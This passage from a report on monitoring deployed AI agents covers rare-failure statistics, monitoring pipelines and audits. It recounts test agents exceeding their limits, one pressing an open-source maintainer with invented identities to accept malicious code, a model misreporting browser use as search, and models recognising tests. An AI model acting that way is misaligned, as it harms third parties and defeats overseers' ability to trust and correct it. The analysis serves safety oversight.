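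Gardhouse and colleagues explain why two common emergency measures may fail with agents. An automatic shutdown needs a trigger specified in advance, which is difficult if the agent keeps meeting new situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and none exists once an agent has published a secret. Yet Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a "safe state". They also note that organisations using such a system have only weak duties to implement its oversight measures.

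The alternative is to limit permissions. The provider can stop the agent from publishing anything, require approval for each publication, or let it work on a copy of the files. Sometimes the provider can also make an action reversible. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, even the slower test in the table, which takes five days, would be fast enough for the files to be restored. Outgoing messages can similarly be held for ten minutes, which leaves time to cancel them.

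Limits make an agent less useful, because customers buy agents to avoid supervising them and each approval takes away some of that benefit. Limits can also fail, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents got out of a test that should have kept them off the internet. A provider still needs monitoring to find out whether its limits work and which permissions cause the most problems.

The claim about agents therefore holds for ordinary, repeated failures, where detecting the first cases prevents thousands more, but it does not justify granting broad permissions now and watching what happens. The provider should decide whether to permit any irreversible action before an agent can take it, based on the worst plausible result.

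### Methods that depend on the type of model

A monitoring plan may also have to work for new kinds of models. Most current monitoring methods assume that a model works with text, and some will stop working if a later model reasons or communicates in another way.

Data on outcomes would remain usable after a change in the model's design. A customer can report a lost folder whatever kind of model deleted it, and the number of unauthorised deletions per million tasks can be compared before and after the change. Incident reports, bug bounties and hospital records don't depend on the model's design either. The command log remains usable as long as the agent acts through recorded commands. If the agent uses a mouse and keyboard instead, the provider will have to record the changes on the computer itself.

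A system such as Clio, which sorts conversations by topic, needs text that another model can read. It would still work on requests from people, but it might not work on exchanges between agents that have developed their own shorthand. Misuse classifiers may need retraining because they learned from the outputs of older models.

Reading chains of thought is the least secure method because it works only if a model reasons in words that people can understand and those words reflect what it is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. Under Measure 7.5 of the Code, a Model Report must cover developments that materially change the risks, such as a chain of thought that becomes harder for people to read. The AI Office should therefore learn of such a change, but the measure does not require the provider to keep the reasoning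 readable.

Before switching models, a provider can measure how much harder it will be to detect misbehaviour from the agent's chains of thought. It could set up 100 tasks in which the agent is known to misbehave and give reviewers only the chains of thought. If they recognise 80 cases with the old model but only 50 with the new one, the provider can check more command logs or restrict the agent's permissions before customers receive the new model.

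## Whether monitoring can catch rare catastrophic failures

The sequential test in the previous section needed about 16 out-of-scope actions to show that an update had made the coding agent worse, but a provider cannot wait for 16 catastrophes. Suppose the agent wipes an organisation's servers and backups in one task out of 100 million. At 10 million tasks a day, that happens about once every ten days, and if the organisation is a hospital, a single case may kill people.

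People who claim that monitoring can "catch" such a failure may mean any of three things:

- noticing the failure after it has happened
- stopping it while it is in progress
- inferring from lesser events, before the first case, that it is likely to happen

Catastrophic failures are often easy to notice. If an agent takes down a hospital's servers, the hospital will contact its supplier whether or not anyone monitors the agent. Monitoring then helps the provider establish that its agent was responsible and protect other customers. Some grave failures stay hidden, however. If a model helps somebody develop a biological weapon, the provider may learn of it only after an attack, or never. Stopping a failure requires an alarm before the damage is complete, which may leave only seconds to act. Unlike noticing or stopping a failure, inferring the risk beforehand can prevent the first one, but it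 relies on the weakest evidence.

### What a clean test record shows

A provider might point out that it has run the agent 100,000 times without losing a server. A short calculation shows how much this proves. If the agent fails in a share p of tasks, and the tasks are independent of one another, the chance that n tasks contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The provider wants the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record. By convention, this is the rate at which only 5 per cent of such tests would come out clean:

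(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 100,000 test runs without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3 in 100,000 tasks. For an agent that handles 10 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one in 100 million, the provider would need 300 million runs without a failure, which is about a month of the agent's workload.

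Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. If none of 3,000 patients had liver failure, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

The bound can also be too low if the testers overlook failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If the agent's checkers recognise only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 600 a day. The test tasks must also resemble the customers' tasks, and no formula can correct for a kind of task the testers left out.

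Replaying real conversations reduces this last problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes conversations with an older model, removes everything after a chosen user message and has the new model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for misbehaviour. The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases to estimate how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur in real use.

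OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. The paper attributes most of its large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able to remove.

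Rarity is harder to overcome, because OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If each of the coding agent's tasks counts as one message, a failure at that limit would happen 50 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Searching for one task in 100 million

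After release, the provider has far more tasks to examine. If its staff read a random 1 per cent of them and never made a mistake, they would find a wiped server about once every 1,000 days. In that time, roughly 100 organisations would have lost a server.

The provider could instead have a program scan every task. Suppose the program detects 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless tasks. It will then raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and one true alarm about every 11 days, so only one alarm in 111,000 will be real.

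No team can investigate 10,000 alarms a day carefully, so the provider adds a second stage in which a slower, more capable model examines the whole log of each flagged task. In this example, the model passes on 95 per cent of the real failures and 1 per cent of the false alarms. Staff then read the logs it passes on and recognise 90 per cent of the real failures among them.

| What the provider does | False alarms left each day | Average time between detected failures |
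|---|---|---|
| Staff read a random 1 per cent of tasks | None | 1,000 days |
| A program scans every task | 10,000 | 11 days |
| A second model reviews the flagged tasks | 100 | 12 days |
| Staff review what the second model passes on | Almost none | 13 days |

The second model removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and only one in 20 of the real failures. After the last step, the provider detects about 77 per cent of the failures.

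Both later stages may do worse than this in practice. The second model receives only tasks that the first program flagged as dangerous, so the harmless ones among them are unusually hard to recognise. If it passes on 10 per cent of the false alarms instead of 1 per cent, staff must read 1,000 cases a day instead of 100. At 15 minutes each, that takes 250 hours instead of 25. Even with 100 cases a day, staff will see about 1,170 false alarms for every real one, and people who almost never find anything tend to look less carefully.

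The calculation also assumes that the provider can examine every task. If it can examine only 7 million of the 10 million daily tasks, as in the monitoring plan, three in ten failures occur in tasks its program cannot check. The program then raises a true alarm about once every 16 days.

With all three stages and full access, the search would reduce the average number of organisations that lose their servers, up to and including the first detected case, from 100 under random sampling to 1.3. This is a large improvement if the harm is serious but limited, but it is not enough if even one failure is intolerable, because at least one organisation would lose its servers before the search detected the problem.

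### Extrapolating from risk scores

One way to deal with the scarcity of failures is to measure how close the model comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. It defines a request's elicitation probability as the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. This gives every request a score, even if ordinary tests of that request have never produced the behaviour.

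Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest scores, and these scores rise in a fairly regular way as the number of requests grows. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of several hundred requests.
2. Take the ten highest.
3. Convert them to a scale on which the extreme values should lie on a straight line, and fit that line.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest probability among a much larger number of requests.

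Suppose the riskiest 1 per cent of requests to the coding agent each have a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ of causing the failure, and the riskiest 0.1 per cent have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the method assumes it will fall by a quarter again each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The riskiest request in 100 million would then cause the failure about 4 per cent of the time. Small measurement errors have a larger effect as the forecast extends to more requests. If the second exponent had been 6.4 instead of 6, this forecast would have been 0.8 per cent, and with 5.6 it would have been 11 per cent.

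The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They compared these forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the extremes.

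| | Extrapolation from the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, on a logarithmic scale | A factor of about 50 | A factor of about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34 per cent | 72 per cent |

The average error was a factor of 50, but 72 per cent of the forecasts from the ten highest scores were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they may lead a provider to release a model that it should have held back.

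Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword indicating success. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The team also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The errors in these forecasts were small, but a model's choice between two written options may be weak evidence of how it acts as an agent.

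Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, which just covers the coding agent's case of going from 100,000 tests to one failure in 100 million. They also assumed that later requests would resemble the ones they had tested, but the agent's customers' requests will change over time, and attackers adapt theirs to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, which would at least keep the sample up to date, and using the highest score so far as a running indicator of danger.

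Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, though later work has reduced the amount needed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by showing why repeated sampling is necessary. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the questions when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent when it answered each one 10,000 times.

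To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers used a technique called importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity so that it produced harmful replies more often, then corrected for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful reply in 50 of 500 attempts, and each of these replies is 10,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/10,000 of a reply, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 100,000. On the test questions, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers for a comparable estimate.

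Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking wording changes can shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question to the model Phi-4, the estimated risk rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A provider that measures the risk for one wording therefore knows little about the risk for similar wordings. The technique needs access to the model's parameters, which the provider has but most outside evaluators lack. It also relies on another model to detect harm, and the researchers have not yet tried it on agents or on models that reason before answering.

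*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that outsiders can use, because it only requires sending a model requests and reading its answers. The method generates requests at random by a fixed mathematical rule, keeps those with the worst results and generates variations of them. If each round keeps the worst tenth, six rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in a million. The researchers tested the method on ten open models and two commercial ones, but they looked for answers that were far too long or repetitive rather than for catastrophic failures. They warn that their probabilities apply to the artificial requests and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

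Such forecasts are good enough to justify precautions. If the coding agent is forecast to wipe a hospital's servers about once a month, the provider should restrict the agent even though the true rate may be ten times lower. But a low forecast is a poor reason to remove a safeguard, because none of these studies tested its forecasts against a real catastrophe, and each measured only behaviour that its researchers had defined beforehand.

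### Counting near misses

The provider can also count near misses. Suppose the agent tries to wipe servers in one task out of 10,000, or 30,000 times a month. Users refuse 99 per cent of these attempts when the agent asks for approval, which leaves 300. A protected backup saves the data in 99 per cent of those cases, which leaves 3 disasters a month, the rate of one in 100 million from the start of this example. The provider would see about 1,000 attempts a day but only one disaster about every ten days.

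The idea that minor accidents can help predict major ones has a long history in workplace safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If such a ratio is stable, a fall in minor accidents means fewer major ones will follow.

The ratio is stable only while near misses and disasters have the same causes and the same barriers keep near misses from becoming disasters. Suppose the coding agent's users grow careless and refuse only 90 per cent of its attempts. The agent still tries 30,000 times a month, but 3,000 attempts now get through and 30 organisations lose their data instead of 3. If the provider counts only the attempts that users refuse, its figure falls from 29,700 to 27,000 while disasters increase tenfold.

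Multiplying the two percentages also assumes that the barriers fail independently. If a customer gives the agent an administrator's password that also opens the backups, the agent can destroy the data and its backups at once. The chance of disaster is then close to the chance that the user approves the command, which is 100 times the calculated figure.

Small accidents sometimes have little to do with large ones. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. The company could learn little about the danger of an explosion by counting slips and cuts. Similarly, a fall in wrong answers from the coding agent is no evidence that it has become less likely to wipe a server.

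The ratio is least reliable for deliberate misuse because attackers, unlike careless users, look for the weakest barrier. A thousand failed attempts by amateurs are little help in predicting whether one attempt by a government's hackers would succeed.

Nobody seems to have established a stable ratio for AI agents, and frequent new versions will make that difficult. The provider can instead measure each barrier separately, by counting how often users refuse a dangerous command and how often customers restore a lost server, and repeat the calculation after every update. The result won't be exact, but it will show which barrier has weakened.

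### An espionage campaign and a test that went wrong

Two cases show what monitoring has achieved against serious harm. In the first, which involved misuse by people, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 that led to the discovery of an espionage campaign. The company disclosed the case on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

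SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They used the coding agent Claude Code to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) notes that the attackers had broken into a small number of the organisations. Anthropic therefore interrupted the campaign while it was in progress, but after the first victims had been harmed.

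The case does not show how often such campaigns happen, because Anthropic cannot count those it missed. Espionage also results from attackers' decisions, not from a fixed chance per task. A single group's decision accounted for all 30 targeted organisations, and next year's number will depend on what such groups want and which tools they prefer.

In the second case, agents went beyond their task without anyone asking them to. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. It did 122 test runs with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, using several invented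 identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of harm to anyone. The agents' unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until the morning of the 28th, when a general security alarm alerted staff to data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI acknowledges that a real-time monitor for the tests could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing one.

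AISI published its findings on 4 August. A second testing organisation announced similar cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The rate of 10 runs in 122, about 8.2 per cent, can't be extrapolated to the coding agent's 10 million daily tasks, where it would imply an implausible 820,000 such runs a day. AISI chose conditions that customers don't get, and it cautions that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted limits. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

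The rate also varied widely between models. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. Those 44 runs don't show that the five models never act this way. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate is still about 7 per cent, even under the same test conditions.

The case shows that such behaviour is possible. AISI is now checking its earlier tests for similar actions that nobody noticed, which may eventually give it a better count for tests of this kind. Estimating how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use would require data from that use, with the filters on and a known number of tasks.

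### Failures without precedent

Critics of monitoring can object that the worst failures may be of a kind nobody has seen. A provider can't train a classifier on examples that don't exist, calculate a near-miss ratio without any disasters, or give a risk score to behaviour it hasn't imagined.

The AISI case partly answers this objection. The institute had not expected its agents to put pressure on real people and had no monitor for that, but it found out because an alarm for unusual network traffic went off. A provider can set similar alarms for large data transfers, new accounts or sudden spending without knowing why an agent might cause them. Searches for unknown problems in simulated conversations have also had some success. Williams and colleagues found that such a search would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But they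 call this limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour.

General alarms work only if the failure leaves an unusual trace. They would probably miss a model that gave dangerous biological advice in what looked like an ordinary chemistry conversation. For dangers like that, a provider has to rely more on testing what the model can do and on withholding the ability from most users.

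### Many copies failing at once

The rule of three treats every task as an independent trial, but all the agent's tasks run on the same model. A rate of one failure in 100 million tasks means about 365 failures in ten years. These might be spread evenly over the decade, or they might all happen on one day if, say, a popular piece of software changes and every copy of the agent misreads the new version. In that case, the provider could go nine years without seeing a failure.

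For a shared failure of this kind, the number of different conditions matters more than the number of tasks. After 100 days without a failure, the coding agent has finished a billion tasks, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures per billion tasks. But if a failure would affect every copy on the same day, the provider has only 100 trials, and the bound is 3 such days in 100. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also acted together, so counting them as hundreds of separate failures would be misleading.

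Releasing a new version in stages limits the damage from shared failures, as it does for ordinary faults. But if 1 per cent of customers receive the version for a month, they give the agent only 3 million tasks. Even if none of them fails, the upper bound is one failure in a million, or 10 a day after full release. The provider would have to continue the trial for more than eight years to lower the bound to one in 100 million. Staged release protects against flaws that appear quickly, but does little against a rare failure or a change in the outside world after every customer has the new version.

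Shared failures are easy to notice. If 365 customers lose their servers at a steady rate over a day, the third loss comes after about 12 minutes. The provider can set an automatic stop that removes permission to wipe servers from every copy of the agent after the third loss in an hour. This would spare most customers, unless all the copies acted within the same few seconds.

### Models that behave differently when watched

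Another objection is that a model may behave well because it recognises that somebody is watching. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The records contained reasoning about how the model was being supervised in 62 to 76 per cent of cases from tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, and in 0.12 per cent of cases from real use.

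GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. This makes replay a more reliable basis for forecasts than conventional tests, although it does not show that the model behaved identically in replayed and real conversations. Agents are harder to test this way because testers must also simulate the replies from the agents' tools. After OpenAI gave its simulator access to the original files and to records of earlier replies, a model shown one real and one simulated record picked the real one about half the time, no better than chance.

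Awareness of a test can also make an agent behave worse than it would in real use. AISI does not know to what extent its agents believed that the people and organisations they targeted were part of a fictional exercise.

When a provider monitors real use, the tasks it watches have real consequences, so good behaviour in them is valuable whatever the reason for it. But an agent that recognises monitoring may behave worse in the 3 million daily tasks the provider can't see, so the customers' own counts are even more important for those tasks.

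### Harm that is faster than review

Staff who need 15 minutes to judge an alarm can't stop a command that takes two seconds. Automatic stops are the usual answer, but how much they disrupt work depends on where the provider places them. If the program with the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate interrupted every task it flagged, it would wrongly stop 10,000 tasks a day, and customers would soon demand a way to switch it off.

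The provider can limit the stop to irreversible actions. Suppose 1 per cent of tasks, or 100,000 a day, include such an action. With the same false-alarm rate, the program would hold back about 100 harmless tasks a day, or one every 14 minutes. A small team working in shifts could review each one before the action takes place. The program would still detect 90 per cent of the attempts to wipe a server, but now before the data were gone.

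This is the only arrangement in the example in which monitoring stops a rare, fast failure, and it works because the provider delays the action. The remaining 10 per cent of failures would go through. The provider also has to decide correctly in advance which actions are irreversible. Sending a message may look harmless, but the message could contain a hospital's patient records. Stopping the agent can also cause damage if it is halfway through moving a database.

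### Sharing near misses

Providers could learn about rare failures sooner if they shared what they found. Five providers with agents as busy as the one in the example would together handle 50 million tasks a day. If all five agents had the same weakness, a failure that occurs once in 100 million tasks would appear on average every two days across the group, instead of every ten days at a single provider. The first provider to see it could warn the others, who could then block the command before it harmed their own customers.

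Near misses would be even more useful, because providers could share them before anyone was harmed. Providers would need to record the same details, especially which barrier stopped the failure and how many tasks their count of near misses covers. Otherwise, a provider that looks hard for near misses will appear more dangerous than one that ignores them.

A company has little reason to tell its competitors that its agent almost wiped a hospital's servers. The Code requires signatories to report near misses only after a serious incident, and those reports go only to the AI Office. A confidential reporting scheme like the one for American pilots would reduce the risk to a company's reputation. AISI could be more open because it had no product to sell. It published its own near miss a week after the alarm, including the mistakes in its test design, so that other evaluators could correct theirs.

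## Judging whether the monitoring works

Incident counts are a poor guide to the quality of monitoring, because a provider that looks harder finds more incidents. A good way to begin an audit is to ask for the last three decisions that monitoring data changed, such as a postponed release, and for the data behind them. If nobody at the company can name one, the monitoring has probably produced documents but had little effect on decisions.

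### Five measures and how to game them

Rao and colleagues describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring as still "nascent", so auditors have no accepted pass marks. The five measures below are proposals, and a provider can manipulate all of them. The results for the coding agent are invented.

| Measure | Result for one quarter | How to improve the figure without improving the monitoring |
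|---|---|---|
| Time from event to detection | Median of 2 days | Start the clock when staff open a ticket; stop searching for old incidents |
| Share of incidents that the provider found itself | 94 of 100 | Record many trivial faults that a program finds automatically |
| Share of reports that led to a correction | 300 of 1,000 | Count a new help page as a correction; make reporting harder |
| Share of planted test cases that the provider detected | 45 of 50 | Warn staff when to expect them; plant only familiar failures |
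| Completeness against outside sources | 12 of 20 | Copy the outside incidents into the records before the comparison |

Detection time is misleading even when nobody cheats, because it leaves out incidents that the provider never detects. Suppose a provider finds 60 incidents after one day each and misses 40 others, so its average is one day. If it later searches its old logs and finds the other 40 after 90 days, the average rises to almost 37 days, although the monitoring has improved. A board that rewards a low average would discourage such searches, so it should look at late discoveries separately and count them in the provider's favour. Detection time should be measured from the event itself, or it will omit delays like the one before OpenAI learned of the Medicare access.

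A provider can be the first to find 94 of 100 incidents and still miss most of the serious ones. If 90 of the 100 were trivial faults and the provider found all of those, it found only 4 of the 10 serious incidents, and victims or journalists found the other 6. The auditor should calculate the share for serious incidents only and read the first record of each one to see who noticed it. A low share is not always a bad sign, since a customer whose files disappear may call the provider before any automated check has finished. It is more worrying when outsiders are the first to notice a problem that only the provider's logs could have revealed early, such as misuse spread over hundreds of accounts.

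Not every report should lead to a correction, because some complaints are mistaken and others describe faults the provider has already repaired. An auditor can draw 30 reports at random, follow each to a decision, and try to reproduce the failures the provider claims to have corrected. If a failure recurs, for example if an agent still wrongly deletes a folder, the provider closed the report without fixing the problem.

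An auditor can test the monitoring by planting cases for which she already knows the right answer. She can open dummy customer accounts, make an agent delete protected files on isolated computers, and check whether the alarm reaches the responsible person and leads to the planned action before the deadline. Detecting 45 of 50 cases gives a rate of 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 78 to 97 per cent. Detecting 9 of 10 gives the same rate, but the interval starts at about 55 per cent. The auditor should also plant harmless cases that look suspicious, because a program that flagged everything would detect every harmful case. The test covers only the kinds of failure she thought of, so the monitoring could still miss others even if it detects every planted case.

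To check completeness, the auditor could search some customers' own logs. Suppose she finds 20 incidents there, and the provider's records contain 12 of them, or 60 per cent. If the provider has recorded 100 incidents overall and is equally good at finding all incidents, the true total is about 167. Biologists estimate animal populations similarly, by trapping animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. The estimate is too low if both lists mostly contain conspicuous incidents. The auditor should take a copy of the provider's records before she reveals which customers she will check.

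### What public incidents reveal

For AI in general, the main attempt to measure whether companies monitor their systems is Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz's *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026). They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, kept relevant cases from 2020 to 2026, and removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents. A program then searched the reports and the database's own labels for evidence that the companies had done what the AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and NIST's voluntary risk framework call for.

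In 77.1 per cent of the incidents, the program found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Companies withdrew, suspended or recalled the system in 57.5 per cent of cases, but mostly after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the others.

The 77.1 per cent figure does not measure how many companies broke the law. Article 72 does not yet bind anyone in practice, and it will cover only high-risk systems in the EU, whereas the study applied it to all 480 incidents from many countries. Newspaper reports about a chatbot's mistake rarely describe the company's internal checks. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence may reflect a gap in reporting, and that incidents that companies find and fix quietly seldom reach the database.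 The true share of incidents found internally is therefore probably higher than 5 per cent.

Mumtaz and colleagues rated 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 24 of the other 456. But the program used both the method of detection and keywords about monitoring to judge compliance, so internally detected incidents were likely to score well by definition. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, but they do not list this overlap between detection method and compliance rating among their limitations. The overlap also undermines their projection that internal monitoring could raise compliance from below 10 per cent to above 85 per cent.

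### The record for medical devices

Medical device makers have had monitoring duties for much longer, but a widely quoted figure suggests that few AI products meet them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI tools for health care include a post-deployment surveillance plan. The figure comes from a review by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* (October 2024).

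A review of the FDA's public approval documents for 692 devices found that the documents for 62 of them, or 9 per cent, included a prospective study for surveillance after release. A manufacturer can have a surveillance plan without such a study, and the public document may not mention the plan. The figure therefore shows how little the public can find out, and the share of devices with a plan may be much higher.

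A later count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked instead for registered prospective trials and found them for 34 devices, or 2.5 per cent. Only three devices had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. These trials are not the same as monitoring, so the difference between this percentage and the earlier one does not show a decline.

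Reports of harm are also a weak source of evidence on AI devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 such devices to 943 reports in the FDA's device database between 2010 and 2023. Two product groups, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98 per cent of the reports, but in their table the four largest product groups account for only 776, or 82 per cent. They caution that the manufacturers with the most reports may simply be the most diligent.

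Many of the reports lack basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the event | 100% | 90% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Some classifications were also wrong. The database listed two deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter, but their families' accounts gave no reason to blame the device. The manufacturer of a heart test reported an injury after a false negative result, then found that an analyst had made the mistake.

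Even complete and accurate reports would miss some failures. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80 per cent chance of disease for each of 100 patients, although only 30 of them have it. No single result is clearly wrong, so nobody has a reason to report one, but the device is badly miscalibrated. They suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in the training data, the conditions of use and the device's performance.

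Comparing problem reports with recalls gives a rough check of whether the reports are complete. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. For 22 of the 43, they found no problem recorded in either the American database or the safety notices of 18 European countries. Some manufacturers may have discovered the fault in their own tests, which would be a success for monitoring, and searches by product name may have missed some reports. Still, a regulator who relied on these two sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a similar pattern in an overlapping group of devices, with recalls for 5.8 per cent but reports of harm for only 5.2 per cent.

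Dolin and colleagues consider current monitoring in clinics too sporadic and reactive. They want each provider to decide how large a fall in performance it will tolerate and then use a statistical test with known error rates. They developed this approach for tools that predict or diagnose, not for language models, but an auditor can still ask any provider how large a decline its monitoring would probably miss.

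Suppose the triage tool normally recognises 95 per cent of urgent cases, and its provider checks 100 urgent cases a month. The provider raises an alarm if the tool misses 10 or more, which would happen by chance in about 3 per cent of months at the normal recognition rate. If that rate falls to 90 per cent, the chance of an alarm in a given month is only 55 per cent. If the provider checks 500 cases a month and keeps a similar false-alarm rate, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. A provider needs this calculation to judge how strongly a month without alarms suggests that the tool's performance has not fallen.

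### The first requests from the AI Office

The AI Office first used its new powers over providers of general-purpose models in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One set covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients.

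It is not entirely clear how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". A company does not have to answer a "simple" request from the Office about an AI system, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. But requests to model providers rest on Article 91, which empowers the Commission to require documents, so the title probably did not make these requests voluntary.

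The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in October may belong to the August set, because Bot Mutiny reports that Virkkunen named the same three subjects when describing them. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. According to Mondaq, the requests to that many companies concerned training data and copyright instead. Arab48 also notes that a request does not establish a breach. No fine or compulsory model evaluation seems to have followed by mid-October.

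The Office's technical capacity is harder to judge than its legal powers. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described how much the Commission relied on companies to volunteer access. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. After four or five meetings, Anthropic had still not given the Commission access to Mythos, which the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested. The Office can now demand access, and a scientific panel of 60 experts can advise it, but its own staff still have to run the tests and interpret the results.

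To judge whether the company's monitoring works, the Office could ask for the alarm records from a week it chooses, the results of tests with planted cases, and a list of the serious incidents that outsiders found first. Access to the model would not show whether the monitoring works, because the alarms are separate from the model. Neither would written answers that only describe the monitoring.

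### Why a duty can have little effect

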